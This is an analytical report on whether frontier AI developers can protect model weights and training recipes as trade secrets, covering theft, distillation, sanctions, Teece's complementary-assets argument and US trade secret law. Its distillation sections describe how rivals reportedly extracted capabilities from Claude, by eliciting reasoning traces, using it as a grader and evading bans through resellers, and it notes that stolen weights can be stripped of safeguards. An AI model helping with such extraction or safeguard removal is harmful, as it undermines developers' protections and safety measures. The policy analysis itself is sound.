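# Whether frontier AI capabilities can be kept as trade secrets

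## What an AI developer keeps secret and how it can get out

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. Customers send questions and get answers, but the model itself stays on computers that the company owns or rents. The companies treat both the trained model and the method that produced it as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because outsiders do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret.

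Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rely on secrecy partly because the alternatives cover little. The lawyer James Gatto (2026) points out in *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?* that copyright does not cover a model's design or training methods. The US patent office normally publishes an application within eighteen months, which ends the secret. A developer therefore stays ahead only while nobody else obtains what it has, and how long that can last is in dispute. A handful of companies may hold frontier capabilities for years if the secrets can be kept, but if they get out within months, many companies will have those capabilities, and so will anyone those companies share them with.

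### Weights

A trained model consists of its weights and a short program that runs them. The weights are billions or trillions of numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. Their final values determine the model's output for any given input. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "weights" to mean "all learnable parameters derived by training".

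The weights of today's leading models probably fill a file of several terabytes, Helen Toner estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A file that size is hard to move over a company network unnoticed, but it fits on a single hard drive.

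The file is an attractive target because it needs no further work. Toner told the senators that whoever has it has the model's capabilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars spent developing it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, says a competitor could serve a stolen model at almost no marginal cost, which is fair if that excludes the chips and electricity every provider has to pay for. A thief could also retrain the model. Many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with things like cyberattacks are in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that someone with the file could remove them and pass on the altered model.

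The developer also can't keep the weights file locked away, because every answer a customer buys comes from a running copy of the weights. *CloakLM* describes these copies as running on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places, and staying the same through millions of requests.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model can keep secret only the method used to make it.

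### The training recipe

That method, the training recipe, covers the choice and cleaning of data, the design of the network, the training algorithms and their settings, and the engineering practice that makes a long training run succeed. Some parts are single numbers. Gatto's examples of possible trade secrets include the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples in each step. A custom training pipeline, by contrast, can take tens of thousands of lines of code, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how developers might protect this kind of know-how.

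Parts of the recipe are in code, design documents and chat messages. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not written down and often cannot. Toner says a valuable secret of this sort can be a few sentences long, perhaps just one. In 2023, she reports, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information on how the company develops its technology, which did not require moving terabytes of data.

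Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted twenty experts, saw no strong correlation between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models. Attention is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Tacit skill, by contrast, mostly gets out when the person who has it leaves.

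A good recipe also stays useful to a thief for longer than a stolen model, because it can improve later models, while newer models overtake the stolen one. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people judge a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that someone who had obtained it before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. But a recipe is worth little to anyone who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to use it, so far fewer thieves can profit from a recipe than from a weight file.

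The two secrets are also partly linked. According to the same study, access to the weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A rival with the full recipe and enough computing power can also train equivalent weights without stealing any.

### Four ways out

Outsiders can break in and steal the weights, insiders can copy them, or the file can leak by accident. Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Thefts could still have gone unreported, since thieves and victims both have little reason to disclose them.

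Knowledge leaves AI developers through their staff and suppliers. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI over an engineer who had left xAI, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to take any secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). In spring 2026, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American developers. By Toner's estimates, that is about the size of a frontier model's weights.

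A rival can extract capability from a model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The rival signs up as an ordinary customer, collects the teacher's answers and trains the student on them, without having to breach the developer's security.

Finally, rivals can legally work out a secret for themselves. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, observes that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that an innovation may give its owner an edge for only weeks or for years. They add that some innovations are visible to anyone who uses the product, such as the basic idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

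### Distillation, then and now

Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all at Google, wanted to get the accuracy of a large, slow network, or of several networks averaged together, from a network small enough to serve to many users. Their networks sorted images and sounds into categories. Such a network gives a probability for every category as well as a best guess. Those probabilities hold a good deal of what the network has learned, and the best guess alone leaves them out. For example, a network shown a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still one far higher than it gives "carrot".

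So the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, which the paper calls soft targets. There is a snag: a confident teacher puts nearly all the probability on one category, and the differences among the others become too small to affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues got round this with a quantity they called temperature. The network computes a score zᵢ for each category i and turns the scores into probabilities qᵢ by the formula

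qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the temperature T is normally 1. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that the scores are 10 for car, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities come to 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they come to 70%, 21% and 9%, and the student now has something to learn from. It trains at the high temperature and goes back to T = 1 for use.

The method worked well on a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 996 after they corrected a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose the correction to suit the test, so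 the second figure slightly overstates the network's performance. The small network had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability that the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

Developers still distil their own models. Toner mentions that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models. A rival using a commercial service usually sees only text, not the full probabilities. It can still prompt the teacher for large quantities of answers and use them as training data, which Toner describes as a common use of distillation today. A text answer is closer to the bare label than to the soft target, so the student gets less information from each example and the rival presumably needs a great many.

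Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude, in more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with all three and supports export controls against China, so it may overstate how much they gained. But its account of their methods is specific, and it describes more than collecting answers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result resembles a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, and a student trained on it learns how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic says Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual traces.

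DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader, giving it a marking scheme and getting marks back. A developer can use marks like these in reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Unlike the 2015 technique, this doesn't require the student to imitate the teacher's output. It may also be harder for the teacher's owner to spot, since ordinary customers ask for grading too.

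None of these methods gives a rival the weights. Toner insists that distillation cannot steal an entire model. It lets a rival speed up or skip some stages of training, but the rival still needs computing power and its own working recipe for the rest.

### Malleability

Hinton and colleagues thought their subject had been held back because people tend to identify the knowledge in a model with its particular numbers, and then find it hard to see how the knowledge could stay the same in a different form. They proposed thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a quite different network could also carry out. Similarly, a programmer can rewrite ordinary software in another language, without keeping a line of the original, and the new program will do the same work. This report uses "malleability" to mean the ease with which people can copy software, including model weights,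 alter it, or rebuild it in another form that does the same work.

A thief who copies a model's weights has the product itself. A thief can also copy the design files for advanced chips, but Toner points out that these are of limited use without access to leading-edge factories, most of which belong to one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

Secrecy may still be useful if it gives a developer enough lead time, the period before rivals match a capability, to sell what it has and prepare the next model. Whether it can do so depends partly on the law, which forbids theft but allows people to study a product they have bought, and has not settled whether distillation is permitted. It also depends on how much of a teacher model's ability a student model acquires, and on whether a company can protect a file that has to run in data centres all over the world, possibly against a foreign intelligence service.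 If someone retrains or rebuilds a stolen model, the owner can take action against them only if it can still recognise the copy. Recipes may take months or years to spread, and an idea that fits in a sentence could spread at a different speed from a skill that took a team years to build. If chipmaking know-how is slow to spread for reasons that do not apply to software, a lasting lead in AI may depend more on hardware than on anything a developer keeps secret.

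## The case that secrecy can hold a lead

Few supporters of secrecy expect the secrets to stay secret for good. They claim that a developer can keep them for long enough to matter. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves so quickly that a delay of even a few months is worth having, so protection need not be perfect.
2. Copying takes money, time and computing power, and defenders can make it take more.
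3. A company that depends on copying a better model stays behind that model.
4. Companies with assets to lose will copy less if law and sanctions put those assets at risk.
5. So a developer that protects its secrets well, though imperfectly, can keep a useful lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this case in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The White House took up part of it on 23 April 2026, when its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. He accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In May, Anthropic published its view of the competition with China in *2028* (2026). In June, the Center for a New American Security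 (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the most detailed proposals in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Besides secrecy, Anthropic and CNAS both want tighter controls on the export of AI chips to China.

### What a delay is worth

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, a developer two years ahead on methods needs a tenth of its rival's computing power to build the same model, and a developer four years ahead needs a hundredth. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they could defend their secrets, so he considered the secrets equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power as a rival. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold.

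Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar rate in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, where he said the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a rival who lacks the last six months of improvements must spend twice as much as the leader to match it, and one who lacks a year's worth must spend four times as much. The advantage lasts only until the rival learns the same methods, so the leader has to keep finding new ones.

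Amodei also spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" when asking for government help against industrial espionage, and added that the thieves "may be succeeding". His remark shows why the secrets are worth protecting, but secrets that short are hard to keep.

Aschenbrenner answered this by pointing to trading firms. Several people had told him they could tell a competitor enough in an hour to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. He thought AI developers could do the same. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets in 2024, but he guessed that only dozens needed the implementation details of any one breakthrough, and a company can vet and monitor dozens of people. I think the comparison is fair for leaks through staff. It is less useful for distillation, because a trading firm doesn't sell its model's answers to anyone who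 opens an account.

The same reasoning applies to weights. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's level of security matters even if it can't stop the best state hackers. A company that keeps out criminals and poorer governments still reduces the number of people who could obtain the weights.

### Making copies expensive

A developer can look for signs of distillation in what a customer asks, who the customer is, where the requests come from and how the customer behaves over time. CNAS describes how Chinese resellers called transfer stations hide most of these signs. They sell access through accounts in other names, route traffic through places like Hong Kong and Singapore, and mix distillation requests with ordinary ones. They can't hide the prompts, though, because the model has to receive a prompt to answer it.

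One customer can also spread a campaign over several companies, for example by reaching the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each company sees only part of it. CNAS wants the companies to share what they see, but they hesitate, partly because of antitrust law and partly because the Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of customers' records. CNAS therefore asks the government to issue guidance that such sharing is lawful. It also proposes a common database of hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. If two companies had matching hashes, they would know they were probably facing the same campaign, without sharing any customer's text.

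Developers can also protect their secrets by changing the product, and many already hide their models' reasoning traces. In October 2026, Anthropic restricted users' ability to alter a conversation's history, which makes traces harder to extract, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

It is less clear whether any of this costs the copiers enough to stop them. CNAS found that one large reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so bans evidently cost it money, but not more than it can afford. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

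Restricting access to chips may work better. Anthropic argues that a company needs a minimum amount of computing power to distil effectively, so tighter export controls would also limit copying. But distillation also eases the chip shortage. CNAS points out that the teacher model produces the training data on American machines, which leaves the copying company's own chips free for other work.

### Whether a copier stays behind

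Kratsios told agencies that distilled models only appear to match the originals, and only on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. In a passage Axios printed, he also wrote that as detection improves, companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the "integrity and reliability" of their models. His prediction depends on detection improving faster than evasion, and the resellers have so far adapted quickly.

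CNAS agrees that distillation makes China a follower, though "an even faster follower". But it in effect disputes that the gains are fragile. It says they build on each other, because a student that has learned from a better model can solve harder problems in its next round of reinforcement learning, and its improved answers can go into the training data for its successor. Other Chinese developers can then distil from the student. This seems more plausible than Kratsios's view, since cutting off access would slow the next gain but a trained model would keep the abilities it already has.

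Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they have gained from distillation. According to CNAS, measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Copying could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of chips that led the companies to concentrate on skills that sell.

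CNAS falls back on the volume of copying. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. CNAS writes that even a third of this exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek's R1 model. A third is 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times as much, so the difference is nearer to one order of magnitude. Of the three companies, MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The volume is still large, but it doesn't measure how much the student models learned.

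### Sanctions

A Just Security article argues that a company that distils an American model can currently expect a high benefit and almost no penalty, and that technical defences can't change this. It proposes raising the penalty in steps. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. Anyone supplying them with controlled American goods, such as advanced chips, would then need a licence, which the department would normally refuse. Next, the president would use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from selling the three companies computing power for training, and to sanction the executives and engineers involved. If the three companies carried on distilling, he would block all their dealings with Americans. At each step the government would state what they had to do to have the penalties lifted.

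CNAS proposes a similar ladder but wants the first full sanctions to fall on the resellers. It also points out that the Commerce Department doesn't treat a model's answers as controlled goods, so an American company might lawfully keep serving a customer on the Entity List. This gap is one reason CNAS supports an emergency order and new legislation, including a bill now before Congress.

Chinese developers have something to lose, since they want American chips and the large American cloud companies offer these developers' open-weight models to customers. The resellers have much less at stake because they can dissolve and return under another name. Just Security concedes that listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*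 (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" against any action.

The deterrent is still untested. Zhou found that by mid-October 2026 the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

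### Aschenbrenner's expectations, two years on

Aschenbrenner expected a few American developers to pull far ahead of everyone else, including open-weight models, unless their secrets leaked. They had not pulled far ahead of China by spring 2026. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, and Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months". Aschenbrenner made his forecast conditional on secrecy, so the narrow gap doesn't quite refute it. The gap could mean that secrets leaked, that distillation worked, or that Chinese researchers found the same methods themselves.

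Aschenbrenner was right that developers would use reinforcement learning and synthetic data to get past the limited supply of human text. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that reasoning models had reduced the need for data in this way. But Aschenbrenner also hoped that the United States could deny China the breakthrough. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released the comparable R1 four months later. White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Amodei, however, credited DeepSeek with the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies, and better secrecy would not have prevented those.

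Aschenbrenner forecast that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. This is hard to check because thefts can go unreported. He named weights and algorithmic secrets as the two things to protect, but the distillation campaigns that alarmed Washington in 2026 did not require stealing either.

Aschenbrenner also thought that only government help could keep out a determined foreign state. NSTM-4 now commits the government to sharing intelligence about distillation campaigns with companies, and a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed defence and intelligence officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting their models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* (2026). These measures fall far short of the isolated data centres and security-cleared researchers he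 had in mind.

### Revenue and security

Supporters of secrecy usually argue that it protects both developers' income and public safety, but evidence about one is often of little use in judging the other.

The commercial argument is that developers spend billions on training and recover the money from subscriptions and other fees, which they can't do if a rival sells much the same thing for less. A lead of several months could be enough if sales in those months cover the costs. It also helps if copies are noticeably worse, since some customers will pay for the better model.

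A copied model that is second-rate by commercial standards can still be good enough to break into a hospital's computers, but delaying the copy gives people time to prepare. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and reports that the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months is valuable if people use it this way. Aschenbrenner wanted a longer lead because he was thinking of AI far beyond human ability. He thought one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making such systems safe, but one or two months would leave none.

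Anthropic says it may be possible to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would meet his standard, but it doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. It also assumes that the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls as well as stopping distillation, so even if the forecast came true, secrecy would account for only part of the lead.

The two arguments also concern different rivals. A developer loses money when any competitor copies its model, including an American one, but CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as copying for a foreign adversary, and sanctions on Chinese companies would not stop a competitor in California. A developer would lose no customers to a foreign army that used a stolen model in secret. Commercial pressure can even weaken security. Aschenbrenner observed that precautions that slow research by 10% may hurt a company competing with less careful ones, even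 if the country would be better off if they all took them.

The developers have a large stake in which policy is adopted. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power by the time it filed to go public in October 2026. Rules that keep cheap copies away from its customers would help it pay for this. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described NSTM-4 as the first major American response to Silicon Valley's complaints. CNAS drew much of its evidence from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

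That is a reason to separate what the companies observe from what they infer. Anthropic can count suspicious accounts and prompts on its own service, and the NSA, CISA and FBI have since made similar accusations in a joint advisory (2026). But Anthropic can't observe its rivals' training runs, so its claim that Chinese developers have kept up partly because of distillation needs other evidence.

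## The case that secrets leak and a lead must rest on something else

Many people in the industry doubt that a developer can protect its capabilities for long, however good its security. Some also say secrecy matters less than its supporters think, because a company that copies a model still lacks the computing power, customers and other things it needs to make money from it. If both claims are right, a developer gains more from building data centres and products than from guarding its methods.

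### Why capability gets out

Rivals can learn from a model's answers and from the engineers they hire. They can learn even from an announcement, because once one company has shown that a capability is possible, others can spend money building it without worrying that it is a dead end. This may partly explain why DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within four months.

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, made this case to his colleagues in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). His memo leaked, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published it a month later in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce". Its researchers regularly left for other companies, so he assumed those companies knew everything Google knew.

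He was more worried about open-weight models than about OpenAI. The weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model, had leaked in early March, and within two weeks hobbyists were retraining it in hours on a single consumer graphics card. They used a technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a set of corrections up to several thousand times smaller. A group from several universities then spent about $300 training a LLaMA variant called Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. OpenAI restricted the use of its service for this purpose, but the group could collect the posted conversations without using the service.

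Sernau was right that outsiders would learn from ChatGPT's answers and that capable open-weight models would keep appearing. But he also thought that giant models were slowing Google down and that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable. In 2025, Microsoft was building a data centre with ten times the capacity used to train OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March 2026, and Anthropic reported an annual revenue rate above $47 billion that May (Peterson, 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*).

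His mistake probably came partly from how he judged quality. He relied on comparisons in which people or GPT-4 chose between chat answers, and these are weak evidence of how well a model does longer, harder work. The best open-weight models have since tended to trail the best closed ones by some months, so the free alternatives he had in mind were not quite comparable. He may still be right about profits. Peterson notes that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, though reports of its later earnings are better.

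Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a company that builds a leading model "may have a winner's curse" (*Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*). Economists use the term for winning an auction by paying too much. The company does all the hard work, he said, but is "one copy away from that being commoditized", meaning buyers could get much the same thing elsewhere and would choose on price. Nadella expected that a fairly capable open-weight model would always be available. A business with good data and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and files, could retrain that model and stop paying for an expensive one.

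Nadella added that the argument "can be made both ways" and allowed that a model far better than all the others would take the whole market. His co-interviewer Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, replied that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen during 2025 from well below 40% to above 60%, while Chinese open-weight models multiplied. If copying had already made models a commodity, that margin should have fallen. But one year of rising margins is weak evidence, and cheaper computing could have raised them as easily as pricing power. Nadella isn't neutral, because Microsoft sells cloud services and office software that would gain from cheap models.

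When Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. TechRound reports that Musk replied, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", and said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology in training. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far. The admission about xAI is believable because it was embarrassing, but his claim that distillation is common across the industry is weaker evidence because it also served to excuse what xAI had done.

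In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang published a letter, which Meta and Microsoft also signed, defending distillation as a ubiquitous and essential technique, according to Caixin. The signatories wanted separate, targeted rules against unlawful extraction. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models and Meta has given models away, so both would lose from broad restrictions.

Distillation may not help developers much, even if nearly all of them do it. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj points out that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. But Anthropic could count only the traffic to its own models. American security agencies have since accused DeepSeek of an organised campaign, dating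 from late 2024, to produce training data for R1.

### Teece's argument

The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner in the early 1970s and brought it to the United States in 1973. EMI lost its market lead within six years and left the business two years later. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper "Profiting from Technological Innovation", uses the case to explain why inventors often earn less than their imitators. The scanner was so complex that hospitals needed training and servicing, and EMI couldn't provide enough of either. General Electric and a smaller rival, Technicare, could reverse engineer the scanner, and they already had service staff and a reputation among hospitals.

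Teece, an economist, calls things like service staff, factories and distribution channels complementary assets, because an invention makes money only in combination with them. His argument goes like this:

1. If an invention is hard to imitate, the inventor has time to build or buy the complementary assets it lacks.
2. If imitation is easy, several firms soon sell the invention and compete its price down.
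3. Customers still need the complementary assets, so a firm that owns a scarce one can charge for it.
4. The profit then goes to that firm, whether or not it invented anything.

An asset gives its owner this power only if rivals can't easily get one too. A running-shoe factory doesn't give its owner this power because it uses mostly ordinary equipment, and Teece calls such assets generic. A specialised asset is harder to obtain, and one in fixed supply becomes a bottleneck. Teece thought that when imitation is easy and established firms control all of a specialised asset, those firms could conceivably take all the profit.

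How far this applies to AI depends on how easy imitation is. Teece's examples of the extremes are the formula for Coca-Cola, which is easy to protect, and the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for allocating resources, which is almost impossible to protect. He judged in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018) that protection is often quite weak for digital businesses.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) argue that hidden weights and tacit knowledge protect frontier developers fairly well for now, much as a secret formula protects Coca-Cola. They expect this protection to weaken as skilled engineers become less scarce and move between companies. But they still expect a few large firms to dominate even if secrets leak, because those firms will control the complementary assets.

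### What a copier lacks

The most obvious complementary asset is computing power. A frontier developer needs far more than it could rent at short notice. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of Meta, which planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, at a cost of roughly $10 billion. Meta could publish a model's weights without giving anyone else those chips. *Going Headless?* (2026), a paper about companies that build AI products for particular industries, classes computing power as generic because anyone can rent it, which is reasonable for a company with modest needs.

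Computing power may be a bottleneck, but the developers don't own most of it. On Teece's reasoning, much of the profit should go to the companies that make the chips and run the data centres. There are already signs of this. Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales in fees. These cloud companies also sell computing power to Anthropic, and some develop competing models.

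A company that copies another's capabilities also starts without customers. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. It isn't clear how loyal such customers are. Many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contract. In July 2026, the cloud platform Vercel announced that open-weight models had reached 29% of the volume on its service.

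Microsoft's experience with coding assistants suggests that customers can be a weaker defence than Teece's argument implies. Microsoft owned GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, and a popular code editor, and it had access to OpenAI's models. Even so, Dylan Patel told Nadella that Microsoft's market share had fallen within a year from well over half to less than a quarter, as customers took up products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Nadella replied that the market had grown enormously. By Patel's figures, Microsoft's revenue from its assistant roughly doubled in that time, to about $1 billion a year.

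Azoulay and colleagues describe a loop in which data from a model's users improves it, and the better model attracts more users. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this loop could become decisive once models learn on the job, because copies of one model could work throughout the economy and pool what they learned. Nadella agreed that a single model in that position would win outright, but he expected different models to lead in different industries and countries. Usage data can leak too. Vicuna's makers, for example, collected conversations that ChatGPT users had posted.

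Finally, a developer can try to stay ahead by moving fast, so that whatever a rival copies is soon out of date. Teece thought in 2018 that an innovator's future income was at risk unless it both kept improving its product and had strong protection against imitation. In the 1980s version of his argument, he cited the Comet, a British jet airliner that entered service years before Boeing's 707 and still lost the market to it. But the Comet had serious design flaws, so it is mostly an example of how a company can waste a lead.

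Investors seem to expect more than a short lead. Peterson calculated what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their early 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. With a 15% discount rate, about three quarters of each company's value came from cash it would earn more than ten years later. A secret that lasts six months can support such a valuation only if the developer keeps finding new secrets or uses the time to acquire assets that last longer.

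A criminal who wants a model for hacking needs enough computing power to run it, but does not need customers or a sales force.

### The charge of double standards

China's government defends distillation as normal. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American officials alleged that the company had distilled American models and threatened sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American officials had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The Georgetown University research centre CSET, which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, observes that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that it is widespread in both countries. The ministry also argued that the very short interval between American and Chinese releases made the charge doubtful.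 That isn't persuasive, because MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

In September, after the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation, the ministry focused more on defending the method. It called distillation "a common practice through which AI models learn from one another", as translated by the China newsletter Sinocism (2026). It accused the United States of using the issue to protect a monopoly on computing power, and American developers of imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. The ministry is right that the technique is neutral. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because Chinese developers publish open-weight models for others to use, while American developers' terms forbid this kind of copying.

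A related criticism comes from Sokhansanj in the United States, who argues that frontier developers trained their models on "the commons of human knowledge" and built them with open-source software and published research. He thinks that letting developers learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from their models would concentrate power further. Developers usually say that training on other people's work is fair use under American copyright law, but many copyright holders disagree.

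The developers' case against the Chinese companies is mainly about how those companies got access. Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February 2026 and accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more in June. Unlike readers of a public web page, the companies behind such accounts had to hide who they were and evade bans. American officials also do not object to all distillation. Kratsios, whose memorandum condemned the Chinese campaigns, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

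This is a good reply where there was fraud, but it doesn't justify a general right to control what others do with a model's answers. It also wouldn't cover a student model trained on conversations that honest users had posted. Writers whose books went into the training data could also object that nobody asked them. But the charge of hypocrisy is about what the law ought to protect, and a developer could be hypocritical and still keep its lead.

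### Questions that evidence could answer

Supporters and critics of secrecy disagree mainly about these questions:

- Does trade secret law forbid distillation itself, or only the deception that sometimes goes with it?
- Can a developer run a model in data centres around the world and still keep a foreign intelligence service from taking the weights?
- How much better does a student model perform than the same model trained without the teacher's answers, and on which tasks?
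- After a thief has retrained or rebuilt a stolen model, can the owner still prove where it came from?
- How many months do rivals take to adopt a new training method, and how often do they discover it for themselves?
- Could a company that knew every secret of a frontier developer get enough advanced chips to use them?
- When a close copy goes on sale for less, do the leading developer's customers stay, and at what price?

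## What trade secret law protects

A trade secret gives its owner much less protection than a patent does. A patent holder can stop everyone else from using an invention, including people who came up with it independently. The owner of a trade secret can sue only people who acquired it improperly, broke a duty to keep it secret, or had reason to know that it reached them through someone who had done either. Companies still sue, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this partly to fierce competition for engineers.

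### The statutory test

Congress defined trade secrets in federal law in 1996, for criminal prosecutions. It amended the definition in 2016, when it also let owners sue in federal court. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers all types of business, scientific and technical information, whether or not it is written down. Model weights, training code and a number an engineer has memorized can all qualify if they meet three conditions.

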